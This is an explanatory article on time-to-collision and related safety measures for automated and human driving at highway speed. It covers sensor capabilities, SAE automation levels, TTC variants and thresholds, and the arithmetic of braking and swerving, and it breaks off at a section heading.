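# Time-to-collision in automated driving: high speed, camera-only sensing and vehicle-to-vehicle communication

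## Closing on an obstacle at highway speed: the basic quantities and the sensors

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes speed or course. Traffic researchers use it to judge how dangerous a situation is. Carmakers use it to decide when to sound a warning or apply the brakes, and testers use it to set up trials of automated cars.

A car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, on a straight motorway in clear weather. Another car has stopped ahead in the same lane, and the gap between the front of the moving car and the back of the stopped one is 200 metres. The gap shrinks by 33.3 metres every second, which is the closing speed. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives a time-to-collision (TTC) of 6 seconds. Whether 6 seconds is enough to stop depends on how soon the car brakes and how well its tyres grip.

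Time headway is the gap divided by the following car's own speed, regardless of the speed of the car ahead. Against a stopped car, the closing speed equals the moving car's speed, so the headway is also 6 seconds. Headway and time-to-collision differ when the car ahead is moving. If it is also driving at 120 km/h, 50 metres in front, the headway is 1.5 seconds, but the closing speed is zero and no collision is on the way. If the car ahead then slows to 100 km/h, the closing speed rises to 5.6 metres per second, while the headway at that moment is still 1.5 seconds. Headway measures how much room there is if something goes wrong, but not whether the gap is shrinking.

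Drivers often leave little room at highway speed. Loulizi, Bichiou and Rakha (2019), in *Steady-State Car-Following Time Gaps*, used radar recordings from the everyday trips of seven drivers on a 13-kilometre stretch of road near Washington, DC. At 108 km/h and above, the drivers' average headways ranged from 0.97 to 1.86 seconds, which would be 32 to 62 metres at 120 km/h. One driver's headway at those speeds was sometimes 0.48 seconds and sometimes 2.99. The sample is small, and the study included only steady following at under 100 metres, so the averages leave out times when drivers stayed farther back. An earlier field experiment by Taieb-Maimon and Shinar, summarised in the same paper, also found short gaps. Drivers asked to keep what they thought was the minimum safe distance averaged 19 metres at 100 km/h, or about 0.7 seconds.

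*A systematic review of definitions of motor vehicle headways* found that researchers define headway in different ways even though traffic engineering has standard definitions. Many traffic engineers measure headway from front bumper to front bumper, which includes the length of a car, and use "time gap" for the bumper-to-bumper version described above. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for adaptive cruise control, also uses "time gap" for that version and calls the distance between the vehicles "clearance". At 120 km/h, including the length of a 4.5-metre car adds about 0.14 seconds, which matters little for a headway of 6 seconds but more for one of 0.7 seconds.

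### Who has to respond

The driver or the automated system has to notice the stopped car and act within those 6 seconds, depending on which features the driver has switched on.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference among engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the whole driving task, on any road a person could manage). For the stopped car, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3.

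Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both at once. At both levels, the driver has to watch the road, spot the stopped car and make sure their own car brakes for it. The software may well brake by itself, but the driver can't rely on it because, according to SAE International, these systems can recognise and respond to only some events, and a person has to handle the rest.

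From Level 3 upwards the term is automated driving, and the system is responsible for detecting the stopped car. At Level 3 a person in the car need not supervise, but must take over when the system asks, and must also react to an obvious mechanical fault such as broken suspension. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks. If a Level 3 system travelling at 120 km/h detected the stopped car with 6 seconds left, it could not rely on asking the person to take over, because it would still be driving for most of the time that remained. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails, the system brings the car to a safe stop unaided, though it works only in the places and conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 removes that restriction.

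The levels describe roles rather than performance. Someone who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver under SAE International's definitions. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on a local street. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts an imminent crash, falls outside the levels. It acts only briefly and does not change the driver's responsibility.

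Adaptive cruise control is the feature most likely to surprise a driver in this scene. It is a Level 1 system that holds a set speed and slows to keep a chosen headway behind slower traffic. Under ISO's standard, it is "not required to react to stationary or slow moving objects", and for a car doing 120 km/h, "slow moving" means below 12 km/h. The more capable versions do try to stop behind a vehicle they have already been tracking. But the car in the scene was stationary before it came into range, so a cruise control could meet the standard and still continue towards it at 120 km/h. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, now under review, keeps the exemption. Carmakers can exceed this minimum, and AEB may still act at a late stage, but a driver cannot tell from the name "adaptive cruise control" whether either will happen.

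The line between assistance and automation is harder to see in products on sale than in the definitions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and controls speed on freeways and crowded city streets, and one Uber driver in San Francisco relies on it for about 95% of his driving. It is still a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible throughout, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Waymo's robotaxis, which operate within mapped areas without a driver, are Level 4.

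Tesla added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). In Europe, it dropped the name after German objections and now sells the system as "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

A supervising driver also has to work out in those 6 seconds whether the car is going to brake. US safety regulators are examining a version of this problem in cases where Teslas ran red lights with the software engaged. Osmonbekov quotes them as asking whether there was "prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond".

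In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which take over the whole driving task. The rules require such a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### What the sensors measure

The example so far has taken the gap and the closing speed as known. A real car has to get them from its sensors. Some sensors measure these quantities directly, while others provide data that software must use to calculate them.

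Radar comes closest to measuring both distance and closing speed directly. It sends out radio waves and times the echo to get the distance. An echo from 200 metres away returns in about 1.3 millionths of a second. Motion also shifts the echo's frequency, just as an approaching siren sounds higher, so the radar can get the closing speed from the size of the shift without waiting to see how the distance changes. At 33.3 metres per second, the shift is about 17 kilohertz on a typical 77-gigahertz car radar.

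Radar measures direction poorly. *Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017), a University of Michigan comparison of human and machine sensing, puts its angular resolution between 0.5 and 5 degrees. At 200 metres, half a degree spans about 1.7 metres, roughly the width of a car, and 5 degrees spans 17 metres, more than four motorway lanes. This helps to explain the exemption in the cruise-control standard. From a car doing 120 km/h, every road sign and bridge ahead has nearly the same closing speed as the stopped car, so a radar with coarse resolution can do little to distinguish an obstacle in the lane from a sign beside it. Braking hard for signs would also be dangerous.

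Lidar times reflections too, but of laser light, and it is much better at direction. Schoettle's figure is about a tenth of a degree, or 35 centimetres at 200 metres, which is enough to place the stopped car in its lane and get some idea of its shape. Each pulse yields a distance. Closing speed usually takes a further step, though a simple one: two scans a tenth of a second apart put the car 3.3 metres nearer, so it is approaching at 33 metres per second. (Some newer lidars read the frequency shift as well and can skip the comparison.)

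A camera records the brightness and colour of light arriving from each direction without emitting a signal, so it measures the stopped car's position only as angles. A car 1.8 metres wide at 200 metres and a truck 2.5 metres wide at 278 metres fill the same angle, about half a degree, so width in the image cannot distinguish them. Software has to estimate distance by recognising the vehicle or using other clues in the scene, then track how the image changes to get the closing speed. The camera also captures details that radar and lidar mostly do not, such as the colour of a traffic light or the wording on a sign.

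The difficulty dates back at least to the 1990s. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes two Mercedes sedans that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted with cameras and computers in 1994. They drove on European highways at up to 130 km/h and could overtake, and in 1995 his team made a 1,600-kilometre trip with the system driving 95% of the time. The system judged distance by comparing video frames taken at different moments, which worked well enough when the sedan was slowly catching up with a vehicle in its own lane. When another car cut in sharply, the system needed several frames to locate it, and at autobahn speed the sedan travelled a long way in that time. Computers and image-recognition software have improved enormously since then, so the example shows where the problem lies but not how large it is today.

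The next table gives Schoettle's typical ranges, with the time a car at 120 km/h takes to cover each one.

| Sensor | Measures directly | Software must infer | Typical range (2017) | Time to cover it at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, closing speed | What the object is; often which lane it is in | 250 m | 7.5 s |
| Lidar | Distance, direction | What the object is; usually closing speed | 200 m | 6 s |
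| Single camera | Light from each direction | Distance, closing speed, what the object is | 150 m | 4.5 s |
| Stereo camera | Light from each direction, at two viewpoints | Distance, closing speed, what the object is | 100 m or less | 3 s |

On these figures, the stopped car 200 metres ahead is within radar range, at the limit of lidar range and beyond the range of either type of camera. This result deserves little weight, because the figures are nine years old and Schoettle gives the camera ranges only as reasonable approximations. A camera has no fixed limit, since its range depends on the lens, the contrast and the size of the object. The human eye has no fixed limit either, but Schoettle gives drivers a range of at least 1,000 metres by day. At night, with dipped headlights, the range falls to about 75 metres for a pedestrian or an object in the road, a distance a car at 120 km/h covers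 in a little over 2 seconds.

All of these figures vary with conditions. Darkness shortens a camera's range but does not affect radar or lidar, which emit their own signals. Heavy rain, snow and fog degrade both cameras and lidar, while radar works in most weather. A building, a hill or a line of trucks obstructs all three because they need a line of sight, meaning an unobstructed path between sensor and object, although radar can sometimes work when the path is partly obstructed.

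In vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), vehicles report their position, speed and braking to each other by short-range radio. The messages do not require a line of sight, and Schoettle gives their range as about 500 metres, but only vehicles that carry the equipment can send them.

Carmakers disagree about which of these sensors a car needs. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla relies on cameras alone because, as Miller reports its reasoning, people manage to drive with eyes and a brain. The disagreement is over whether cameras with a clear view of the stopped car can measure the gap and the closing speed early enough for a car at 120 km/h to respond.

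Better sensors would not solve every problem, however. A van driving between the two cars may hide the stopped one until the van swerves out of the lane, or a driver alongside may be about to change lanes without signalling. Can any on-board sensor foresee what those other vehicles will do, or does the information have to come from the vehicles themselves?

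## Time-to-collision: what it measures and what it misses

Time-to-collision began as a way of judging roads. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed it to American highway researchers as a unit for rating how dangerous a near miss had been. Crashes are so rare that collecting enough of them can take several years even at a busy urban junction, according to Davis, Hourdos and Xiong in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*. Near misses happen far more often, and engineers hoped that counting them would show which junctions were dangerous before more people got hurt. But observers first had to agree on what a near miss was, and a time in seconds is easier to agree on than an impression of danger. Researchers now use the term "surrogate safety measure" for any quantity taken from ordinary traffic or near misses and used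 in place of crash counts.

Hayward's definition, which Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, quotes, is the time two vehicles need to collide "if they continue at their present speeds and on the same path". For one car following another, that gives

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

as long as the gap is shrinking. If the gap is steady or growing, the TTC is infinite (some authors call it undefined). For the driver 50 metres behind a car that has slowed from 120 to 100 km/h, it is 9 seconds.

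In a typical near miss, the TTC falls as the vehicles approach, reaches a minimum after a driver brakes or swerves, and then rises again. Hayward used that minimum to measure how close the vehicles had come to colliding. Because TTC assumes that vehicles hold their speed and course, it gives the time until contact if nobody reacts. This is useful when one car is already closing on another, but less useful when the danger lies in a change that has not happened yet.

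*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines TTC more generally, as the earliest time at which both vehicles would be in the same place, using any model to predict how they will move. The simplest model assumes constant speed.

### Ten metres apart at 120 km/h

Two cars are driving at 120 km/h, one 10 metres behind the other. The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite. Then the leader brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If the follower does nothing, it hits the leader 1.7 seconds later at a closing speed of 43 km/h.

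TTC becomes finite as soon as the braking starts, but it overestimates the time left. Half a second into the braking, it is 2.6 seconds, when the collision is only 1.2 seconds away. It drops below 1.5 seconds, a common alarm level in research, 0.9 seconds before the collision. People take 1 to 1.3 seconds on average to respond to an obstacle, according to studies cited in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), so a driver who waited for that alarm would hit the car in front.

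Modified TTC, which includes acceleration, does better here. If the closing speed is c and is growing at a rate a, the vehicles meet at the time t when

gap = c × t + ½ × a × t²

With a closing speed of zero, a relative acceleration of 7 m/s² and a gap of 10 metres, modified TTC is 1.7 seconds, which is correct from the first instant of braking. Just before braking begins, modified TTC is infinite, as ordinary TTC is.

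Including acceleration in time-to-collision also requires a good estimate of it, which is harder to get than an estimate of speed. In simulations in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025), calculating acceleration from speed and smoothing out the noise delayed the signal by about a quarter of a second. Few drivers accelerate or brake at a steady rate for long. Citing earlier research, Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022) note in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* that assuming constant acceleration can make a prediction less realistic than leaving acceleration out.

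Time headway shows the danger in this case, because 0.3 seconds is dangerously short whatever the leader does next. Another option is to calculate the gap that would be left if both cars braked as hard as they could and the follower started late by its driver's reaction time. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) includes a measure of this kind. In this case, with equal brakes and a one-second reaction time, the follower covers 33 metres before it starts to slow, so the calculated gap is minus 23 metres, meaning the cars crash.

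Inverse TTC is closing speed divided by gap. It is popular in cruise-control design because it rises with danger and falls smoothly to zero when the gap stops shrinking, whereas TTC goes to infinity, which is harder for software to handle. But inverse TTC contains the same information as TTC, so it also misses the danger of tailgating at equal speed. For two cars 10 metres apart at the same speed, it is zero.

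### The same two seconds at different closing speeds

A TTC of 2 seconds can describe a car 10 metres away and closing at 5 metres per second, or one 60 metres away and closing at 30. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the deceleration that just avoids contact is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, which simplifies to

deceleration needed = closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC)

The factor of 2 appears because a braking car closes the gap at half its initial closing speed on average, so it has twice the TTC to slow down. The slower approach needs a deceleration of 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking, while the faster one needs 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop on a dry road. The required TTC, the smallest at which braking can still prevent a collision, therefore grows with closing speed.

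Researchers usually call this quantity the deceleration rate to avoid a crash. Definitions vary, so published figures should be compared with care. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the speed difference divided by the closing time, which is twice as large if the closing time is the TTC. When the leader is braking too, the follower has to match the leader's deceleration in addition to this rate. In the tailgating case, a follower that brakes at once needs 7 m/s², while one that waits a second needs nearly 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve.

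The table applies these measures to three situations in which the follower travels at 120 km/h. The last row uses braking at 7 m/s² and a one-second reaction time.

| Measure | 10 m gap, equal speeds | 10 m gap, closing at 5 m/s | 60 m gap, closing at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Infinite | 2 s | 2 s |
| Time headway | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Inverse TTC | 0 | 0.5 per second | 0.5 per second |
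| Deceleration needed if the leader holds its speed | 0 | 1.25 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Gap left if both brake hard | −23 m | −45 m | −52 m |

By headway, the 60-metre case is the safest of the three. By the deceleration needed, it is the most dangerous.

TTC also doesn't measure how severe a crash would be. It is zero at the moment of contact, whether one car nudges another or hits it at motorway speed. Van der Horst, a Dutch researcher whom Antonsson quotes, found that severe conflicts have a low minimum TTC, but that not every conflict with a low minimum counts as severe. Antonsson's company sells a competing measure, so it has a reason to emphasise TTC's faults, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

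### A truck in the next lane

A car travelling at 120 km/h is 22 metres behind a truck travelling at 80 km/h in the next lane. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives a TTC of 2 seconds, but the car will drive past the truck. The TTC is low because the path prediction wrongly puts both vehicles in the same lane.

Two-dimensional TTC deals with this by checking both directions. The calculation first finds when the car's front would draw level with the truck's rear, and whether the two would overlap sideways at that moment. It then finds when their sides would meet, and whether they would overlap lengthways at that moment. Each time is valid only if the vehicles would overlap, and the TTC is the smaller valid time. If the truck stays in its lane, there is no sideways overlap, so the TTC is infinite.

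A small error in the estimated heading can make an ordinary overtake look like an emergency, or hide a real one. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide and the truck 2.5, and each is in the middle of its lane. That leaves 1.35 metres between their sides. The truck would close that gap in 2 seconds if it drifted sideways at 0.7 metres per second, which at 80 km/h takes a heading less than 2 degrees off the line of the road.

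Behera and colleagues found a further problem with long vehicles. A two-dimensional formula published in 2023 assumes that both vehicles point the same way, but a tractor and its trailer point in different directions during a lane change. They rotated the measurements to allow for each vehicle's heading, predicted the trailer's path from the tractor's, and used the smaller of the tractor's and trailer's TTCs. In 30 simulated scenarios of a truck cutting in front of a car, the new version identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, against 7 of 15 for the 2023 formula, and its average error in timing them was about 20% smaller. In one sideswipe, the conventional TTC predicted a crash at first but stopped predicting it about a second after the truck began to move over. The simulator supplied nearly perfect data, however. Every scenario also ended in a collision, so the test could not show how often the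 new formula would raise a false alarm beside a truck that stays in its lane.

Assuming the worst about other vehicles leads to false alarms. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues replayed simulated drives and worked out the moment after which no manoeuvre could have prevented the crash, given what the other vehicle did. A good measure should raise the alarm by then. They compared a conventional TTC, with an alarm at 1 second, against a worst-case measure, which assumes the other vehicle does its best to cause a collision. During an ordinary overtake, the TTC correctly gave no alarm, while the worst-case measure predicted an unavoidable crash in 0.6 seconds. When the other vehicle did cut in, the worst-case measure gave the alarm in time, but the TTC gave none because the vehicle was still in the next lane. In a third drive, both vehicles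 moved into the same lane and crashed. The TTC failed because the leader was faster, and the worst-case measure failed because it represented each vehicle as a single circle that didn't cover the corners. With only one simulated drive of each kind, the results show how the measures can fail but not how often.

TTC can also miss close calls in crossing traffic. If two cars on crossing roads miss each other by half a second but were never on course to occupy the same spot at the same moment, the TTC is infinite throughout. Engineers often use post-encroachment time instead, which is the time between one vehicle leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it (half a second in this example). It requires no prediction, but it can be measured only after the event, so a car cannot use it to decide when to brake.

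### Where the 1.5-second threshold comes from

Many studies count a TTC below 1.5 seconds as dangerous. Davis and colleagues trace this threshold to the early use of the Swedish traffic conflict technique, a method for observing near misses, at an urban intersection. Observers there called a conflict serious if the TTC was under 1.5 seconds when someone began to brake or swerve.

A given TTC is more dangerous at higher speeds. A car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h with 1.5 seconds left needs to brake at 4.6 m/s², which is firm but possible. At 120 km/h it needs 11.1 m/s², and most drivers will crash unless they can steer round the stationary car. The Swedish researchers ran into this problem when they moved on to rural junctions, where traffic is faster, and ended up grading conflicts by TTC divided by closing speed. Apart from a factor of 2, this is the inverse of the deceleration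 needed. American researchers working on collision warnings reached a similar solution in 2002, using simulator and test-track data to draw boundaries between low-risk, near-crash and crash situations based on both gap and closing speed.

A threshold also has to be defined for a particular moment in the encounter. Hayward uses the minimum, which occurs after someone has reacted, while the Swedish method uses the value when the reaction starts, so the same encounter can be serious by one method and harmless by the other. The minimum also depends on a single reading, which might be an error. *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis* (St-Aubin, Saunier and Miranda-Moreno, 2015) recommends the 15th percentile of the readings instead.

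Two other measures account for how long the danger lasts. Time-exposed TTC is how long the TTC stays below a threshold. Time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below the threshold it falls, by adding up the shortfall over time. With a threshold of 2 seconds, an encounter that spends 2 seconds at a TTC of 1.5 seconds and another that spends 2 seconds at 0.5 seconds have the same exposed time. Their integrated values are 1 and 3 seconds squared, so only the integrated measure reflects the greater danger of the second encounter. Both measures require choosing a threshold.

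### Whether low values predict crash counts

Hayward's idea was that near misses could replace crash counts, and researchers have been testing it since the 1970s with mixed results. In the studies that Davis and colleagues review, some sites with more conflicts had more crashes. At others there was no relation, or the sites with more conflicts had fewer crashes. Part of the explanation is that the studies mixed mild conflicts with serious ones. Another part is simple arithmetic:

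expected crashes = number of conflicts × crashes per conflict

Using the 1.5-second definition, early Swedish work estimated about one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. At that rate, a junction with one crash a year has about 270 serious conflicts a day, and drivers avoid a crash in almost all of them. If drivers at another junction fail to avoid a crash twice as often, it will have twice the crashes with the same number of low TTCs. To predict crashes, engineers need to know how often drivers have to brake or swerve and how often that fails.

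Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of a crash by fitting a statistical curve to the lowest TTCs in ordinary driving and extrapolating to a TTC of zero. When Campbell and colleagues did this in 1996 with data from instrumented cars, the curve put the probability at zero. They suggested that crashes may not be extreme cases of normal driving. A driver looking at a phone behaves differently from one who follows a little too closely, so more data on the second driver will not show how the first behaves. A later study used post-encroachment times at intersections and allowed for traffic flow, and its predictions matched the crash record at some sites.

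Johnsson and Laureshyn object to the minimum TTC because, when it is above zero, it describes how a crash was avoided, whereas the TTC at the start of the evasive action describes a situation that could still have ended in a crash. They add that studies in which human observers judged the conflicts show much stronger correlations with crashes than recent studies with automatic detection. However, this compares separate studies, and Davis and colleagues' review lists one that Johnsson and Laureshyn cite, by Migletz and colleagues in 1985, among the mixed results.

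Software can easily find the minimum time-to-collision, but detecting when a driver started to react is harder. Johnsson and Laureshyn's method compares each road user's track with about 50 tracks of people who crossed the same junction unhindered, and takes the reaction to start when the track no longer matches any of them. For right-turning vehicles and cyclists, the results agreed well with the judgements of four experienced observers. The method failed when a road user was already reacting to someone else, and conflicts were more common in those situations.

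More recent evidence is more favorable to conflict counts in general. *Breaking Down Video-Based Conflict Monitoring*, by the engineering consultancy Kittelson, describes a study of 15 intersections in Pennsylvania. Engineers reviewed 100 events at each intersection that software had flagged on video, and found a strong correlation between the conflicts they confirmed and five years of crashes. However, the engineers had removed the false alarms by hand, and the result does not isolate the contribution of TTC.

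### Picking out the dangerous moment

A car's warning system must predict whether the current approach is about to lead to a crash, not how many crashes a junction will have next year. Jiao and colleagues tested TTC on the warning task against a measure that a neural network had learned from data.

The generalised surrogate safety measure scores how unusually tight a spacing is. A neural network learns from normal driving, with no crashes in the data, how much room road users leave each other in given circumstances, such as their speeds and directions. It can also account for weather, lighting and the last few seconds of movement. If P is the share of normal spacings larger than the present one, the score is the base-10 logarithm of ln 0.5 ÷ ln P. A median spacing scores 0, one tighter than 999 in 1,000 scores 2.8, and the score goes to infinity as the spacing goes to zero. In one analysis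 the alarm level was 2.52, which corresponds to a spacing tighter than about 99.8% of those in similar circumstances.

Such a measure can rate two cars 10 metres apart at equal speed as dangerous, which TTC cannot. But it treats common behaviour as safe, so where most people follow too closely, a network trained on their driving will rate close following as safe. The drivers in Loulizi and colleagues' recordings kept average headways of one to two seconds at highway speed.

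The test used recordings from the cars of more than 3,300 American volunteers, including 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes. Quieter stretches of the same drives served as examples of safe driving. The researchers scored each measure on precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of dangerous events it detected).

| Result | Learned measure | Two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|
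| Area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Best precision with at least 80% recall | 89% | 87% |
| Best precision with at least 90% recall | 81% | 67% |
| Median warning before impact or closest approach | 2.6 s | 2.8 s |

TTC performs well if missing one event in five is acceptable. When it is set to catch nine in ten, a third of its alarms are false. The share of false alarms would be higher on the road for both measures, because dangerous moments are much rarer in ordinary driving than in this test.

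The difference comes mostly from sideways movement. TTC is still competitive when a car closes on another in its own lane. In the 1,787 rear-end events, its area under the curve was 0.869, level with or slightly ahead of the learned measure's 0.858, although the learned measure did better at high recall. A third measure, based on the evasive action needed, beat both with 0.911. In the 611 events with a vehicle in an adjacent lane, the learned measure led TTC by 0.771 to 0.698, and in the 93 crossing and turning events TTC did not reach 80% recall at any setting. Jiao and colleagues' abstract describes their measure as consistently better in accuracy and timeliness across types of interaction, which is more than these figures support.

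The test's design also has a weakness. The recordings do not show which object was the hazard, so it was chosen by a vote among the measures, including several versions of the learned measure. Events without a clear winner were excluded, which left 2,591 of 4,875. Events on which the measures disagreed were the most likely to be excluded, and they might have been the most informative. Near-crashes made up 96% of the remaining events, so the results provide little evidence about actual crashes.

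### Measures for human drivers and for automated cars

Developers of automated cars use these measures for much more than warnings. In their review of criticality metrics, as the measures are called, Westhofen and colleagues list uses that include planning a path, monitoring risk during a drive, searching recordings for dangerous scenes and deciding whether a car has passed a test. These uses differ in how well they tolerate false alarms. When someone searches a large set of recordings, a second check can remove them, but a planner that braked for every false alarm would be dangerous on a motorway. Westhofen and colleagues find TTC suitable for emergency braking behind another vehicle and for filtering motorway data, but advise against relying on it alone at urban intersections. They also urge great care with measures designed for studying human behaviour, including TTC.

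Weast, Elli and Alvarez (2021) argue in *To Err Is Human* that it should be possible to calculate whether an automated car is safe, with a yes or no answer, whereas TTC gives only a rough indication of risk. They reason that people have to estimate and be cautious, but an automated car can measure its surroundings precisely, and its makers know how quickly it reacts and how hard it brakes. Weast and colleagues favour measures that the Institute for Automated Mobility published for self-driving vehicles, and maintain that these are more informative about human drivers too.

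De Gelder and colleagues describe an existing rule that sets the minimum distance at which a follower can still stop safely if the leader brakes at a specified rate and the follower responds after a specified delay. If both cars are travelling at 120 km/h and brake at 7 m/s², a person who needs a second to react has to stay 33 metres back. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 6.7 metres, so it could tailgate at 10 metres and still meet the rule. TTC does not reflect this difference, because it is infinite for both drivers when the cars are moving at the same speed.

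But the answer can easily change from yes to no. If the automated car can brake at only 6.5 m/s², because its tyres are worn or its load is heavy, it needs 12.8 metres and the 10-metre gap is too short. The following car may have data on its own braking capacity but has to estimate the leader's. De Gelder and colleagues also point out that rules of this kind assume "correct" driving and do not suit situations where drivers behave otherwise. Such situations will be common as long as automated cars share the road with people.

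Their own method, PRISMA, also takes into account who is driving, but gives a probability of a crash instead of a yes-or-no answer. It starts from the present situation, such as the car's speed and its distance from the one ahead, and uses recorded traffic to estimate what the other vehicle might do over the next few seconds. It then simulates many of these possible futures, with a model of either a human driver or a particular automated system driving the car. The risk is the share of simulations that end in a crash. The simulations take too long to run in a moving car, so the researchers run them beforehand and interpolate between the results.

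This risk estimate has so far been demonstrated only for one vehicle following another. It could not be shown to be better than TTC or any other measure, because nobody can observe the true risk of a situation that happened once and ended safely. The test was instead whether the estimate moved in the expected direction when the situation became more dangerous.

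## The time and distance needed to avoid a crash at high speed

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to avoid the crash. The minimum TTC threshold depends on the closing speed, how quickly the car responds and how hard it can brake.

### Stopping for an obstacle

During the delay, while the system recognises the obstacle, decides to act and builds up pressure in the brakes, the gap keeps shrinking at the full closing speed. Then the car decelerates, and the closing speed falls to zero, averaging half its initial value on the way. Adding the two distances gives the smallest gap from which the car can avoid an obstacle that is stationary or moving steadily:

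gap needed = closing speed × delay + closing speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Dividing by the closing speed gives the required TTC:

required TTC = delay + closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The delay adds the same amount of time at every speed, while the braking term grows in proportion to the closing speed. The table assumes a short delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. The last two columns give the speed at which the car hits a stopped vehicle if its system starts to respond at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, the common research threshold.

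| Speed | Needed on a dry road | Needed on a wet road | Impact speed, dry | Impact speed, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m, 1.5 s | 31 m, 2.2 s | 0 | 33 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 46 m, 2.1 s | 73 m, 3.3 s | 49 km/h | 64 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 69 m, 2.5 s | 110 m, 4.0 s | 70 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 96 m, 2.9 s | 156 m, 4.7 s | 91 km/h | 105 km/h |

A threshold of 1.5 seconds is just enough at 50 km/h on a dry road. At 120 km/h, it leaves 50 metres. The car travels 17 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 33, and hits the stopped vehicle at 91 km/h with 58% of its kinetic energy left. With no delay, it would still hit the vehicle at 73 km/h.

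Raising the threshold to 2.9 seconds at every speed would make a car approaching a queue at 50 km/h brake hard from 40 metres away, almost twice the distance it needs, when its driver might have been about to brake gently anyway. The threshold therefore has to vary with closing speed rather than the car's own speed. A car doing 120 km/h behind a truck doing a steady 80 km/h needs only 1.3 seconds and 14 metres to avoid a crash.

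By these figures, a system travelling at 120 km/h has about 3.1 seconds on a dry road, and 1.3 seconds on a wet one, to detect the stopped car 200 metres ahead in the opening example, determine that it is stationary and in the same lane, and reach the confidence needed to brake. The 156 metres needed on a wet road is slightly more than the 150 metres that Schoettle gave in 2017 as a typical range for a single camera. To stop within the dry-road distance of 96 metres, a car on the wet road would have to slow to about 93 km/h.

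The figures assume the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle, so they include no safety margin. At 120 km/h, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 3.3 metres to the stopping distance, so a person who takes a second longer to react than the system needs 33 metres more. Braking at 6 m/s² instead of 7 m/s² adds 13 metres.

### Steering round it

A car can also swerve, and the time this takes depends much less on speed. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide and one is directly behind the other, the moving car has to shift 1.8 metres sideways to clear the stopped one. With a steady sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², that takes

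√(2 × 1.8 ÷ 5) = 0.85 seconds

The TTC needed to swerve does not depend on the closing speed. Leaving out the delay, it is 0.85 seconds, and a car that starts braking at 7 m/s² at that point can stop in time only if the closing speed is below about 43 km/h. At higher closing speeds, a car can wait longer to steer than to brake. With a half-second delay for both, a car doing 120 km/h has to start responding 96 metres away to brake, but only 45 metres away to swerve. Between those two points, for about a second and a half, it can still swerve but can no longer stop in time.

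The difference between braking and swerving times is larger on a wet road. If grip falls by the same proportion for both, the time needed to swerve rises from 0.85 seconds to 1.1, while the time needed to brake rises from 2.4 seconds to 4.2. Swerving time increases less because it is inversely proportional to the square root of grip.

An emergency braking system that brakes hard at the last moment when the car can still stop may interrupt a driver who was about to change lanes normally. But if the system waits until it is too late to swerve, braking from 120 km/h will reduce the impact speed only to about 96 km/h.

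A complete swerve also takes more time and space than the 0.85 seconds needed to clear the obstacle. At that point the car is moving sideways at 4.2 metres per second, and cancelling that movement at the same rate takes another 0.85 seconds and 1.8 metres. The car ends up 3.6 metres to the side, a full motorway lane. That lane has to be free of traffic, including vehicles approaching from behind, so the car needs a good view to the side and rear as well as ahead.

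The tyres also need enough grip, which braking and turning share. If they can provide 7 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 5 m/s², about 4.9 m/s² is left for braking, because the two accelerations act at right angles. The car must also stay stable while swerving and straightening up. A tall, loaded van or a car towing a trailer may skid or roll over in a manoeuvre that an ordinary car would handle. The calculation also ignores the time the car takes to build up sideways acceleration. A failed swerve may end in a crash at nearly full speed, possibly with somebody who was not in danger before.

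### When the car ahead brakes
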